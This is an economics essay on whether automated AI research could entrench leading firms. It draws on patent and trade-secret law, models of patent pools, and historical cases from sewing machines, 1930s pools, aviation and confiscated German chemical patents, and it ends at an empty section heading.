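# Automated research and the concentration of economic and technological power

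## How inventions become market power

Automated research and development (automated R&D) is research in which AI systems do much of the work of choosing, running and interpreting experiments, or of writing designs and code. AI systems already do some of the inventing inside AI companies. If they come to do most of the world's inventing, the owners of the best systems might invent faster than everyone else, invest the profits in even better systems, and gain a permanent lead. Alternatively, rivals might copy them within months, and most of the gain might go to customers. The worry is entrenchment, in which a leader's position becomes harder and harder for rivals to overturn. A firm can be very large without being entrenched, because it can still lose its customers to a better product within a few years.

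An invention alone gives nobody market power. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that an invention is information, which any buyer can reproduce at little or no cost, so an inventor without legal protection could sell it about once. He also argued that information, once it exists, is best used when it is free to everybody, so any device that rewards the inventor by keeping others out leaves the invention underused. The main such devices are patents and trade secrets.

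### Patents and secrets

The American government's guide *What is a Patent* defines a patent as a government grant for an invention that is new, useful and not obvious. According to the USPTO, the agency that grants American patents, a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, but not the right to do these things herself. The owner of an older patent that covers part of her invention can stop her. So if one firm holds the patent on an engine and another holds the patent on an improvement to it, neither can sell the improved engine without the other's agreement.

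A patent generally lasts 20 years from the application date, provided the owner keeps paying fees. In return, the inventor must publish a description of the invention. The statute, quoted in the USPTO's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications*, requires the description to be clear enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, so that the public has it when the patent expires. Anyone may then use the invention, unless other unexpired patents cover the same activity. A company that keeps patenting improvements can therefore stop others from making the current version of a product long after its first patent has expired. The published description is also not always enough, because some technologies require extensive teaching by the inventor or another experienced user, as Gilbert (2006) points out in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Firms sell this practical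 knowledge, called know-how, separately, since the patent does not disclose it.

Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret publishes nothing. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, most countries protect information as a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection requires no registration and has no expiry date. But the law forbids only dishonest ways of obtaining the secret, such as theft or breach of contract. A competitor may use the secret after discovering it independently or, in general, after buying the product and taking it apart. According to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an independent inventor can even patent what another firm has been keeping secret. Nevertheless, businesses use secrecy more than any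 other form of protection, as Pooley (2013) observed in *Trade Secrets*.

Secrecy protects processes better than products because a company can keep a process on its premises. An AI system that a laboratory uses only for its own research is one such process. WIPO also counts records of failed attempts as possible trade secrets, since a rival who had them could avoid repeating the failures. A laboratory that automates its experiments will accumulate many of these records.

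### Getting past other people's patents

A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents that a company has to license or avoid before selling a product. In *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, Shapiro (2001) imagines a company that wants to make a new graphics chip. The design probably infringes several patents and the manufacturing process several more; the patent office granted nearly 5,000 patents relating to microprocessors in 1998 alone. The patents in a thicket may belong to many owners or to a single company.

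A patent owner has more bargaining power once production has begun. A manufacturer that learns of a patent early can often design around it, so it would pay little for a licence. Once its factory is running, changing the design is expensive, and the patent owner can ask a court to stop production. Demanding a high fee at that point, based on the cost of switching rather than on what the invention contributed, is called hold-up.

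Firms can resolve a patent thicket by private agreement. Two companies whose patents cover each other's products can sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents. This does little to help a newcomer with no patents to trade. Several owners can instead form a patent pool and license their patents as one package, usually to anyone who will pay.

A court or government can oblige a patent owner to grant a licence, either free or at a set fee. In the United States, these compulsory licences have often come through consent decrees, which are settlements of government lawsuits that a court approves and can enforce. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2011) describes the terms of a decree as generally the least that the Department of Justice will accept in place of a judgment.

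The lawsuits usually rest on antitrust law, the American law against monopolies and agreements that suppress competition. Pools fit awkwardly within it because they are agreements among competitors. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed a pool of patents on cracking, a method of making gasoline. The pool's members produced 55 percent of cracked gasoline. In the 1940s the Court ruled against the Hartford-Empire pool, which set production quotas for its licensees and had more than 600 patents on the machines that made 94 percent of American glass containers.

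### Four patents, one product

The economic case for patent pools goes back to 1838, when the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot considered a brass maker who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Shapiro applies the same reasoning to patents.

Suppose a product needs four patents, each with a different owner, and costs nothing to make apart from the licence fees. Many makers compete to sell it, so its price equals the sum of the four fees. The number of units buyers take is 100 minus the price, so they take 50 units at a price of 50. Each owner sets a fee without consulting the others. If the other three fees add up to 60, an owner who charges f sells 40 − f licences and earns f × (40 − f), which is highest when f is 20. The same calculation holds for the other owners, so all four charge 20. The price is then 80, the makers sell 20 units, and each owner earns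 400, for a total of 1,600.

A pool sets one fee, F, for the whole package. It earns F × (100 − F), which is highest when F is 50. The makers then sell 50 units and the pool earns 2,500, or 625 for each of the four owners. Buyers pay less and the owners earn more than when each owner sets its own fee.

The separate owners cannot reach the pool's price by cutting their fees one at a time. If one owner cuts her fee from 20 to 12.5, a quarter of the pool's price, the total falls to 72.5 and sales rise to 27.5. Her earnings fall from 400 to about 344, while the other three owners, who keep their fees at 20, go from earning 400 each to 550.

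The total price rises with the number of owners. In this example, two would charge about 67 in total and ten about 91. Shapiro proves that, in general, the percentage markup over cost with N owners equals N divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent), while a single monopolist's markup equals 1 divided by the elasticity. Four owners charge less than four times the monopoly price because buyers grow more sensitive to price as it rises. Here the elasticity is 4 at the four owners' price of 80 and 1 at the monopoly price of 50, so both formulas hold.

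All of this assumes that the maker needs every patent. If each patent instead covers a different way of making the same thing, the maker needs only one, and the patents are substitutes. An owner who asks 20 loses her business to one who asks 19, and the undercutting continues until the fee is close to zero and buyers take about 100 units. A pool would end the undercutting and raise the fee to 50, even though it lowered the price from 80 when the maker needed every patent.

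| | Price | Units sold | Owners' income | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four patents needed, separate fees | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| All four patents needed, one pool | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Any one patent enough, separate fees | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Any one patent enough, one pool | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

Buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

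Shapiro concludes from his model that antitrust authorities should welcome package licences for patents that complement each other and be wary of them for substitutes. In practice, the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Owners who want a pool have a strong incentive to call their patents complements, and a patent that has ready substitutes while engineers are choosing a design can become indispensable once they have chosen. The model also takes the patents as given, so it does not show whether the members of a pool keep inventing once they have stopped competing.

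### Monopolists and challengers

How long a lead lasts depends on who makes the next invention. Arrow argued that a secure monopolist has less incentive to invent than an outsider, because part of its earnings from the new technology would only replace its earnings from the old one.

With the same buyers but a cost of 60 per unit, a monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of 400. An invention that cuts the cost to 40 would let it charge 70, sell 30 and make 900, a gain of 500. If competing firms instead make the product and sell it at cost, an outside inventor can charge them a royalty of 20, the whole saving, on each of the 40 units they sell, and earn 800. If the invention cuts the cost to 10, the monopolist gains 1,625 and the outsider 2,025. The difference between their gains can never exceed the monopolist's old profit of 400, so that profit matters proportionally less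 for bigger inventions.

Arrow's result holds only under narrow conditions. His monopolist is protected by barriers that keep every newcomer out. He treats a company as closer to a competitive firm if newcomers can attack its temporary monopoly with their own inventions. His result therefore gives no reason to expect a leading AI developer with several close rivals to put less effort into inventing. Arrow also assumes that the inventor can charge everyone who uses the invention, and Gilbert shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Where several firms can independently invent and use the same process, more competitors usually means a smaller share for each and less reason to invent, which favours the large firm. An incumbent may also patent alternatives to its own technology just to keep them from challengers, a strategy that later became part of the argument over Xerox.

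Twenty years earlier, by contrast, Schumpeter had argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large companies with some shelter from rivals were often the ones that innovated, because they could finance research and plan far ahead. He thought the competition that mattered came from new products and methods that ruin existing firms, a process he called creative destruction. Patents helped large companies, in his view, as brakes allow a car to go faster. Monopoly, he wrote, is "in general no cushion to sleep on". One of his examples was the Aluminum Company of America. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its metal fell by about 88 percent and its output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400, though its patent protection had ended in 1909.

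The aluminium example supports Schumpeter's argument less than he wanted, because nobody knows what several competing producers would have done in the same decades. He objected that his critics simply assumed many small firms would have done as well. That was a fair objection, but he had no evidence that they would have done worse.

He also expected research to change. "Innovation itself is being reduced to routine", he wrote, the business of teams of trained specialists, and he thought the giant firm would eventually make the individual entrepreneur superfluous. Automated R&D takes this much further, with one difference that affects how entrenched a firm can become. His specialists could resign. Arrow noted that staff who move between firms spread information, and WIPO reports that employees may generally take their skills and experience to a new employer. A company that uses AI systems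 in place of some human researchers has fewer employees who can leave, so it loses less information this way.

The empirical studies don't clearly favour either man. Gilbert found little evidence that monopoly promotes new products, some evidence that competition does, and modest support for the idea that large firms profit more from process improvements because they apply each one to more output. An AI system that speeds up research looks like this kind of improvement, because it is worth more to an owner with more research to apply it to.

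In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) argues that the disagreement between Arrow and Schumpeter largely disappears when we consider what a firm stands to gain. A firm has reason to innovate if a better product would win or protect profitable sales, and if rivals can't copy it so quickly that the profit disappears. Arrow was right that companies have less reason to innovate when they will keep their customers anyway, and Schumpeter was right that innovation needs a reward. When customers find it hard to switch, a challenger can win few sales and so has less reason to compete for them.

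### Markets, research capacity and political influence

People who call the AI industry concentrated may be referring to market share in a product, the capacity to invent, or political influence. A company can have a lot of one and little of the others.

The usual measure of concentration in a product market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, one with four equal firms scores 2,500, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the use of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability, at about 1,150 and cloud computing at 1,410. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. By this measure, the market for models is among the less concentrated parts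 of the industry. Even a high score would not show that a leader is entrenched, since a firm may win its share by being better. Better evidence would be a leader that keeps its customers after rivals have offered something superior or cheaper, or prices that stay high for years while costs fall.

Market share does not measure the capacity to invent. A developer could serve a tenth of the market and still run the world's best research system internally. Entrenchment here would mean that a gap in research speed widens with each generation of systems, despite well-funded rivals' efforts to close it, because they cannot buy the chips or learn the methods. Past cases in which a government forced a company to open its patents allow a sharper test. Researchers can measure follow-on innovation, meaning later inventions that build on the earlier ones, usually by counting the later patents that cite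 the opened ones. If outsiders invented more than they otherwise would have, the patents had been holding them back. If they did not, the obstacle may have been know-how or money.

Akimitsu takes up the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Lobbying expenses are weak evidence of this, since companies lobby against each other and often lose. Stronger evidence would be rules that the leading firms helped to write and that newcomers cannot afford to meet, an exemption from a law that everyone else has to obey, or a government that depends on one developer for its own systems and has to rely on that developer's account of how dangerous they are.

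## The first patent pools: sewing machines and aircraft

Shapiro's model of patent pools does not settle whether members keep inventing. American sewing machine makers formed the country's first patent pool in 1856. No regulator supervised it, so its members could set their own terms, and it lasted long enough for economists to compare invention before, during and after it.

### The sewing machine wars

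In September 1846, Elias Howe received a patent for passing a second thread through a loop in the first to form a lockstitch, the stitch sewing machines still use. The patent covered practically any device that sewed a lockstitch, and a federal court upheld it in 1852. Howe charged manufacturers $25 for each machine and made none himself. *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (Lampe and Moser 2011) puts the fee at about a quarter of the average price of a machine, while an earlier paper by Lampe and Moser put it at almost half.

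A manufacturer who paid Howe still could not build a good machine without infringing somebody else's patent. Isaac Singer had bought a patent on a horizontal sewing surface, and Wheeler & Wilson owned one on a mechanism that fed the cloth to the needle. *A Stitch in Time* (Mossoff, 2009) calls this a patent thicket. The owners sued each other and tried to frighten each other's customers. Singer's company warned newspaper readers that anyone who bought a rival's machine could be forced to stop using it and pay damages. One of these notices appeared on 25 October 1856, the day after the companies had settled their disputes. The three largest makers built nearly 16,000 machines between 1853 and 1856, so if the suits halted production, as some histories report, the halt can't have been long.

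Under the peace agreement, Howe, Singer, Wheeler & Wilson and a third manufacturer, Grover & Baker, formed the Sewing Machine Combination. The three manufacturers accounted for 93 percent of the industry's output. The Combination held nine patents, and a maker needed all of them to build an up-to-date machine. Grover & Baker contributed none of the patents but got in because its president, Orlando Potter, had thought of forming the pool.

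Manufacturers paid the Combination a fee for each machine they made. Members paid much less than outsiders:

| From | Members' fee per machine | Outsiders' fee per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1856 | $5 | $15 |
| 1860, when Howe renewed his patent | $1 | $7 |
| 1867, when Howe's patent expired | none | $5 |
| 1870 | none | $3 |

Part of the money went into a fund for lawsuits. The members kept at least $10,000 in it, more than most small manufacturers sold in a year, and divided the rest. Howe had no machines to sell and depended entirely on licence fees, which had brought him about $2 million by 1867. He therefore wanted many licensees and insisted on at least 24, but the Combination never reached that number.

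Outside licensees could set their own prices. The agreement limited each of them to 1,000 machines a year, but nobody seems to have enforced the limit, since one licensee sold 1,788 in 1859 without penalty. A later president of Singer recalled that the Combination would license any manufacturer with a good machine, unless the machine was an "offensive imitation" of another licensee's. Members had no duty to add later patents, so the pool ended on 8 May 1877, when the last of its original nine patents expired.

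The pool lowered fees, as the model predicts. In 1856, even an outsider paid less for all nine patents than Howe alone had been charging.

### What happened to invention

Lampe and Moser counted the patents that each sewing machine manufacturer received between 1850 and 1885. To separate the pool's effect from other influences on the industry, such as the sudden demand for uniforms during the Civil War, they compared the change in members' patenting with the change at other manufacturers over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Outside the pool years, a member received about two more patents a year than a comparable firm. During the pool years, that lead shrank by about 1.6. The members together received about three patents a year from 1857 to 1861 and two a year in the late 1860s. In 1879, two years after the pool ended, they received nine.

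The years just before the pool are a less reliable baseline. Its future members received ten patents in 1855, nine of them Singer's, after averaging fewer than three a year. A company that expects to negotiate or go to court has good reason to patent everything it can, whether or not it has invented more.

Patenting by outsiders, who received most of the industry's patents, also slowed, though less steadily. Sewing machines rose from 1.1 percent of all American patents in 1856 to 2.7 percent in 1858, fell to 0.6 percent in 1867, and recovered to nearly 1.5 percent by 1882. Lampe and Moser found that in Britain, which had no pool, sewing machine patents kept rising gradually throughout the period. This makes it less likely that American patenting slowed simply because a young industry had used up its easy inventions. However, outsiders' patenting in the United States did recover to about 150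 patents in 1873, while the pool still existed, though by then it charged them only $3 a machine.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, so Lampe and Moser also collected sewing speeds from advertisements, company records and exhibition reports. The fastest machine made 200 stitches a minute in 1845 and 2,000 in 1856. The record then stayed at about 2,000 for as long as the pool lasted. It had reached 2,500 by 1889, and by 1890 a licensee was selling a machine that made 4,000. Lampe and Moser estimated that speeds improved more slowly in the pool years, but the result was not statistically significant. The faster machines they cite also date from more than a decade after the pool ended, which makes it less likely that its end led to them.

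The evidence is better on the kind of machine that people chose to invent. Howe's patent did not cover the chain stitch, which was the closest substitute for the lockstitch but plainly worse. It comes undone easily when made with one thread and leaves a bulky seam when made with two. From 1850 to 1855, inventors received about four chain-stitch patents and three lockstitch patents a year. From 1857 to 1862, they received 21 for the chain stitch and 12 for the lockstitch. After the pool ended, they received four for the chain stitch and 21 for the lockstitch. New manufacturers followed the same pattern. Only seven of the 27 that entered between 1850 and 1856 sold chain-stitch machines, but all nine that entered in 1857 did. After 1877, only one of 26 entrants did.

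This surprised Lampe and Moser, because regulators had feared that a pool of complementary patents would become so attractive to manufacturers that nobody would bother to develop an alternative, even a superior one. In sewing machines, the terms for outsiders seem to have made the difference. A newcomer selling lockstitch machines paid up to $10 more per machine than members did and risked a lawsuit. The pool brought 15 of the cases that reached a judgment and was the defendant in only three, all arising from one licensee's complaint that a competitor had received a better deal. Selling a cheaper, worse machine was safer. For about 15 years, American inventors put considerable effort into a stitch that most manufacturers dropped as soon as they could freely use the lockstitch.

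### Twenty pools under the New Deal

Findings from a single industry may not apply to others, but the 1930s provide more cases, because Franklin Roosevelt's government relaxed antitrust enforcement in the hope of speeding recovery from the Depression. The National Industrial Recovery Act exempted most American industries from antitrust law from 1933 to 1935, and strict enforcement returned only after 1938. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, studied 20 pools that formed between 1930 and 1938, in products ranging from machine tools and radio parts to Phillips screws and furniture slip covers.

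The design depends on how the patent office classifies patents. An examiner puts each patent in a narrow technical category, or subclass, and often lists a few related subclasses as cross-references. The Phillips screw patent, for example, belongs to a subclass for threaded fasteners, and the examiner cross-referenced subclasses for the machines that make such fasteners. Lampe and Moser compared 433 subclasses that contained at least one pooled patent with 828 that examiners listed only as cross-references for pooled patents. The two groups had followed similar trends before the pools formed. The data cover 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948.

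After a pool formed, a subclass produced 0.36 fewer patents a year for each pooled patent it contained, a fall of 14 percent relative to the average of about 2.5 a year. The decline began after the pools formed and grew from about 9 percent in the first five years to 17 percent later. The 14 percent figure comes from Lampe and Moser's 2016 article; their 2012 working paper reported 16 percent.

Some of the missing patents may have been worthless ones that firms would have taken out only to use in lawsuits. If so, the decline should shrink when important patents count for more. When Lampe and Moser weight each patent by how often later patents cited it, the decline shrinks only to 11 percent, so most of it seems to be a real loss of invention.

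Nearly all of the decline in patenting occurred in subclasses where the pool had combined the patents of two or more competing firms. Where only one firm had contributed patents, the pool's members had not been competing to improve that technology, and patenting changed little. Weaker competition can account for this difference, but reduced litigation and simpler licensing cannot, because all the pools may have brought those benefits.

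Colour film illustrates such a loss. In the early 1930s, Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were separately developing a single colour film to replace Technicolor's expensive three-strip process. They pooled their patents in 1934, and the work slowed. Consent decrees ended the pool in 1948 and 1950. Kodak soon introduced the new film, and the share of films made in colour rose from 20 percent in 1950 to 58 percent in 1954. The Second World War took place during this period, so the pool is probably not the only reason for the delay.

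The study's sample leans towards pools that the government later thought bad enough to sue, which matters for policy. The researchers took the patent lists for 13 of the 20 pools from consent decrees, and an early draft by Lampe and Moser mentions leaving out 12 pools that Congress had investigated but that never faced an antitrust suit. The 14 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of the harm such pools did in a decade of lax enforcement, but a poor guide to the modern standards pools that the Justice Department reviewed before they opened.

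### The Wright patent and the aircraft pool

Orville and Wilbur Wright kept their aircraft level by twisting its wings, but their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the outer edges of the wings in opposite directions. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) describes the dispute over this claim. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder, used hinged wing flaps instead, as some French designers already had. The Wrights sued him in 1909, arguing that their patent covered flaps too, and Orville won in 1914, after Wilbur's death. Curtiss then turned to W. Benton Crisp, who had been Henry Ford's lawyer in a similar suit over the automobile patent. Crisp had him slightly change how the pilot controlled the flaps, and the Wright company had to start litigating again.

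Orville Wright sold his company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, pressed the patent claim against all other manufacturers. By 1915 all aircraft used flaps, so no manufacturer could easily design around the patent. Wright-Martin demanded $1,000 per aircraft and sometimes got it. Curtiss obtained his own patent in 1916 and also wanted royalties from the rest of the industry.

In January 1917 the government, which needed aircraft for the war in Europe, asked the companies to settle. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed a patent pool. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee offered a royalty of 1.25 percent, while Wright-Martin wanted 5 percent. It also promised more orders to manufacturers that cooperated and threatened to have the government take the patents from those that did not. Congress passed legislation that would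 have allowed the government to do this. Wright-Martin gave in, and in July the manufacturers set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool.

Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. Of the $200, Wright-Martin received $135, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Once Wright-Martin had collected $2 million or its patent had expired, Curtiss would get $175 per aircraft, also up to $2 million. Even these terms caused an outcry in the newspapers about an "aircraft trust", and the association soon cut the fee by half. Bittlingmayer reports that royalties came to $4.36 million by 1933. Wright and Curtiss had each received $2 million, which left $360,000 for the owners of all the other patents.

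Members also had to share any patents they obtained later. Other members could use these for free unless a board of three arbitrators decided that an invention was a radical departure or had cost enough to deserve payment. Between 1929 and 1935, the board considered claims on 159 patents. By the end of that period, it had refused 87 and awarded money for 51. A member could resign, but the patents it had contributed stayed in the pool. The agreement covered aircraft structures but not engines or instruments.

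*Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* describes accusations of monopoly that began almost as soon as the association formed. Investigators repeatedly cleared it, but in 1972 the Justice Department sued, arguing that it reduced competition in research. The following year Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, cited the aircraft agreement as an example of a pool that was "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The members gave up the agreement under a consent decree in 1975, and the association dissolved in 1977, according to Archives West's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association records, 1843-1979*.

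Bittlingmayer doubts that the pool held back invention much. He concedes that a company has less reason to invent something patentable when its competitors can use it for free. But the pool's members could still compete on design, price and everything else the agreement left out, and they evidently did. Douglas built none of the aircraft in American passenger fleets in 1932, 93 percent of them in 1944 and 27 percent in 1965. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles an hour to over 500. In the pool's last years, only about 8 percent of new American aerospace patents belonged to it.

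These are good reasons to reject the idea that the pool stopped the industry from advancing, but they are less useful for judging whether it slowed the inventions it covered. Jet engines contributed greatly to those cruising speeds, and the agreement did not cover engines. Nobody has compared shared and unshared aircraft technologies over the whole life of the pool, as Lampe and Moser did for the pools of the 1930s.

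### Did patents stall American aviation?

The usual justification for the government's intervention is that patent disputes had nearly halted the industry. Archives West repeats this account, as do Lampe and Moser, who note that American production rose from 83 aircraft in 1916 to 11,950 in 1918. The increase is very little evidence for this account, because the United States declared war in April 1917 and its government began buying huge numbers of aircraft, so output would have risen sharply under almost any patent arrangement.

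Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that there was no hold-up. In their view, the government was the main buyer of aircraft and wanted to pay lower royalties, so officials invented the hold-up to persuade Congress to threaten the patent owners. Their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), traces the story to letters that officials wrote without factual support and that later historians treated as evidence. It adds that the Wrights licensed their patent early and, after winning in court, never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing. Curtiss went on to build the leading American aircraft business.

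*The Patent Wars*, which reviews their findings, adds that production, patenting and investment were all growing before 1917, and that manufacturers repeatedly told the government they could fill larger orders than it was placing. The 5 percent royalty was not unusually high, since the American military was paying 18 percent on machine guns.

Matt Levy, a patent lawyer for a technology trade association, replied in Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), which quotes a *New York Times* report of December 1916 that Wright-Martin wanted at least $10,000 a year from every manufacturer. The company's president said of those who could not afford this, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." A trade paper called the terms practically prohibitive for most American builders. Another newspaper had written in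 1914 that aviation had been dormant since the Wrights' victory and that everyone in the industry was afraid to move. Levy wrote with patent reform in mind, as did Katznelson and Howells, whose summary opens with an attack on the Obama administration's campaign against "patent trolls".

The newspaper reports show that Wright-Martin did make the demand and that officials did not invent it. Because of the $10,000 minimum, a builder with sales below $200,000 a year would have paid more than 5 percent, so terms that were normal for a large company could be ruinous for a small one. On the larger question, Katznelson and Howells have the better case. The demand came only a few months before the government stepped in, so it cannot explain years of slow growth, and the defendant in the main lawsuit was the most successful manufacturer in the country. Bittlingmayer reports that some firms were reluctant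 to accept government contracts for fear of being sued, which suggests that the patents would have caused more trouble as orders grew. But a shortage of customers explains the low output of 1916 at least as well.

Katznelson and Howells also suggest that the pool may have depressed invention, since patenting fell and sales hardly grew for a decade after it formed. They present this as a hypothesis, and the end of the war could instead explain these trends. Military orders collapsed, and by 1920 American manufacturers were asking for protection against cheap war-surplus aircraft from Europe.

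### Which terms went with less invention

The clearest warning sign in these pools is that they joined companies that had been competing to improve the same thing. The New Deal study tests this directly by comparing technologies within the same pools. Outsiders produced about 97 percent of the patents, and the decline is just as large when Lampe and Moser exclude members' patents, so reduced effort by members cannot be the main problem. Lampe and Moser suggest that once rivals had joined forces, an outsider faced all of them together in court, and sometimes also an agreement among them to divide the market. Outsiders would then have had little reason to work on improvements they had little chance of selling.

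The terms offered to outsiders are therefore at least as important as the arrangements among members. The sewing machine pool licensed almost anyone and let them set their own prices, but it charged outsiders three times as much as members at first and seven times as much after 1860. New firms responded by making inferior machines. An equal fee would have kept most of the benefit of the single licence without giving newcomers this reason to avoid the best technology.

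The case against requiring pool members to hand over future patents is weaker than it looks. Such a duty might discourage research, because a company pays for an invention and its competitors get it free. Floyd Vaughan, a historian of the patent system whom Lampe and Moser quote, thought the aircraft pool had destroyed its members' incentive for basic inventions in this way. But the duty can also prevent a member from using a new patent to hold up the others. Sixteen of the 20 New Deal pools had a similar rule, which leaves too few without one for a useful comparison. Members of the Sewing Machine Combination could keep every new patent for themselves, and they still took out fewer patents.

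## German chemical patents and the breakup of IG Farben

In November 1918, Congress took the American patents of Germany's chemical companies, and American firms soon received licences to hundreds of them. The government's threat to take aircraft patents had already led American aircraft manufacturers to pool theirs in July 1917. After the Second World War, the Allies broke up IG Farben, which the largest German chemical makers had formed by merging. The German chemical industry thus went through compulsory licensing and a breakup, which governments also use as remedies against monopolies.

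### Invention by salaried chemists

Bayer, BASF and Hoechst began in the 1860s as makers of synthetic dyes. By the end of the century they employed university-trained chemists in company laboratories, where teams worked through families of related compounds and patented the useful ones at home and abroad. This was an early example of the routine, organised invention that Schumpeter later expected to replace the individual entrepreneur. The companies also moved beyond dyes. At BASF, Carl Bosch turned Fritz Haber's laboratory method of making ammonia from the nitrogen in air into an industrial process.

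German companies received 70 percent of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910, as Moser and Voena (2012) report in *Compulsory Licensing*. American producers worked mostly with natural, wood-based chemicals and lagged well behind in synthesis. In 1914, the United States imported 90 percent of its indigo from Germany. Patents only partly explain this dependence, because few American companies could have made the dyes even if they had been free to. But the patents also gave those companies little reason to learn, since they could not sell a patented dye without a German rival's permission.

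The war removed German competition, but the patents remained in force. A British naval blockade stopped German exports, and the last shipment of dyes reached the United States in March 1915. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to almost 70 cents in 1917, when the Navy needed it for uniforms.

### The seizure of the patents

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917. At first, the Act let American firms use enemy-owned patents only if this helped the war effort. In March 1918, Congress allowed the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy property, to sell what he held. One week before the Armistice, it extended the confiscation to all enemy-owned patents. The Custodian wrote of destroying "Germany's great industrial army on American soil", so his aims went beyond relieving a shortage of dyes.

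A new corporation, the Chemical Foundation, took over more than 4,700 patents and began licensing them in 1919. It offered non-exclusive licences to any genuine American firm, on equal terms and at fees below the market rate. Newcomers therefore had no reason to avoid the best technology, unlike under the sewing machine pool. Moser and Voena count 326 licensees and 727 chemical patents licensed by American companies. Most of the licences date from 1919 to 1922.

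### American invention under the licences

Moser and Voena compared 336 technical subclasses in which an American firm had licensed at least one German patent with 6,912 other subclasses in the same branches of chemistry. Their data cover almost 129,000 American patents from 1875 to 1939. After 1918, American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed subclass, an increase of nearly 25 percent relative to the average of 0.62. Moser and Voena round this down to about 20 percent in their conclusions.

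The effect falls to 16 percent if subclasses that the patent office created later are excluded. If each patent counts only in its main subclass, and not in those that examiners listed as cross-references, the increase is 8 percent and no longer statistically significant, although the effect of each additional licence remains significant.

The increase also took years to appear. It first became statistically significant among patents granted in 1927 and reached its full size in 1931. Since the patent office usually took two to three years to approve an application, the strongest growth in applications began in about 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences. After 1932, American patenting in licensed subclasses was over 40 percent higher than the comparison with other subclasses would predict.

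Americans may have invented more simply because the Germans had been away, rather than because of the licences. If so, French inventors, who also lagged behind Germany but could not get licences, should have patented more in the same subclasses, but they did not. This test cannot rule out the effect of American tariffs, which protected American producers from both French and German competitors. The tariffs covered the whole industry, but they would have helped most where imports had been largest, and Americans tended to take licences in those fields. A comparison within indigo is more convincing because all indigo makers had the same shortage and the same tariff. American patenting in indigo also grew more in the subclasses with licences.

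The licensees also chose which patents they wanted. Americans had produced 85 percent of the patents in the subclasses where the Foundation had patents to offer, but only 50 percent in those where they took licences. Moser and Voena argue that this makes their estimate too low, since inventors in a weak field need longer to catch up. A weak field also has more room to improve, so the estimate could instead be too high. They therefore repeated the analysis using the number of patents the government had seized in each subclass, which the licensees did not choose. Each additional seized patent was associated with about 9 percent more American patents a year.

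### What the patents left out

The long delay occurred because American companies now had permission to make German chemicals but did not know how. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's patents and all of its production machinery in the United States, but could not make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else could run the machines. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated patent and failed.

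In its patents on the Haber-Bosch process, BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but deliberately left out which catalysts to use and how to prepare them. American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. The legal duty to describe an invention properly therefore gave licensees little protection. A similar problem arose decades later, when genetic testing data remained secret after the patents were no longer in force.

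In 1916 Du Pont tried to buy the missing knowledge through an agreement with Levinstein, a British dye maker that had bought a confiscated Hoechst factory and was willing to share what it had learned about indigo. Du Pont's first batches still came out green. During the recession of 1920 it had to cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217, and the remaining chemists washed their own dishes. Du Pont eventually succeeded through long experimentation and also recruited dye chemists from Germany.

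Moser and Voena's figures for Du Pont suggest how much a company learns from using a technology itself. Each licence that Du Pont held was associated with about four times as many additional Du Pont patents as a licence held by another American firm in the same subclass. Moser and Voena do not claim that the licences caused the additional patents, since Du Pont may have taken licences in areas where it already planned to do research.

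Other evidence also suggests that the knowledge was in people's heads. In 1945, Allied investigators studying IG Farben's fuel and chemical processes already had evacuated documents and the results of earlier interrogations, but two of them, Faragher and Horne, went back in July to question the scientists again. A compulsory licence is a slow remedy when a technology depends on such knowledge. For quicker results, a court would probably have to make the patent owner train its licensees, or at least let its staff join them.

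### Whether the German companies invented less

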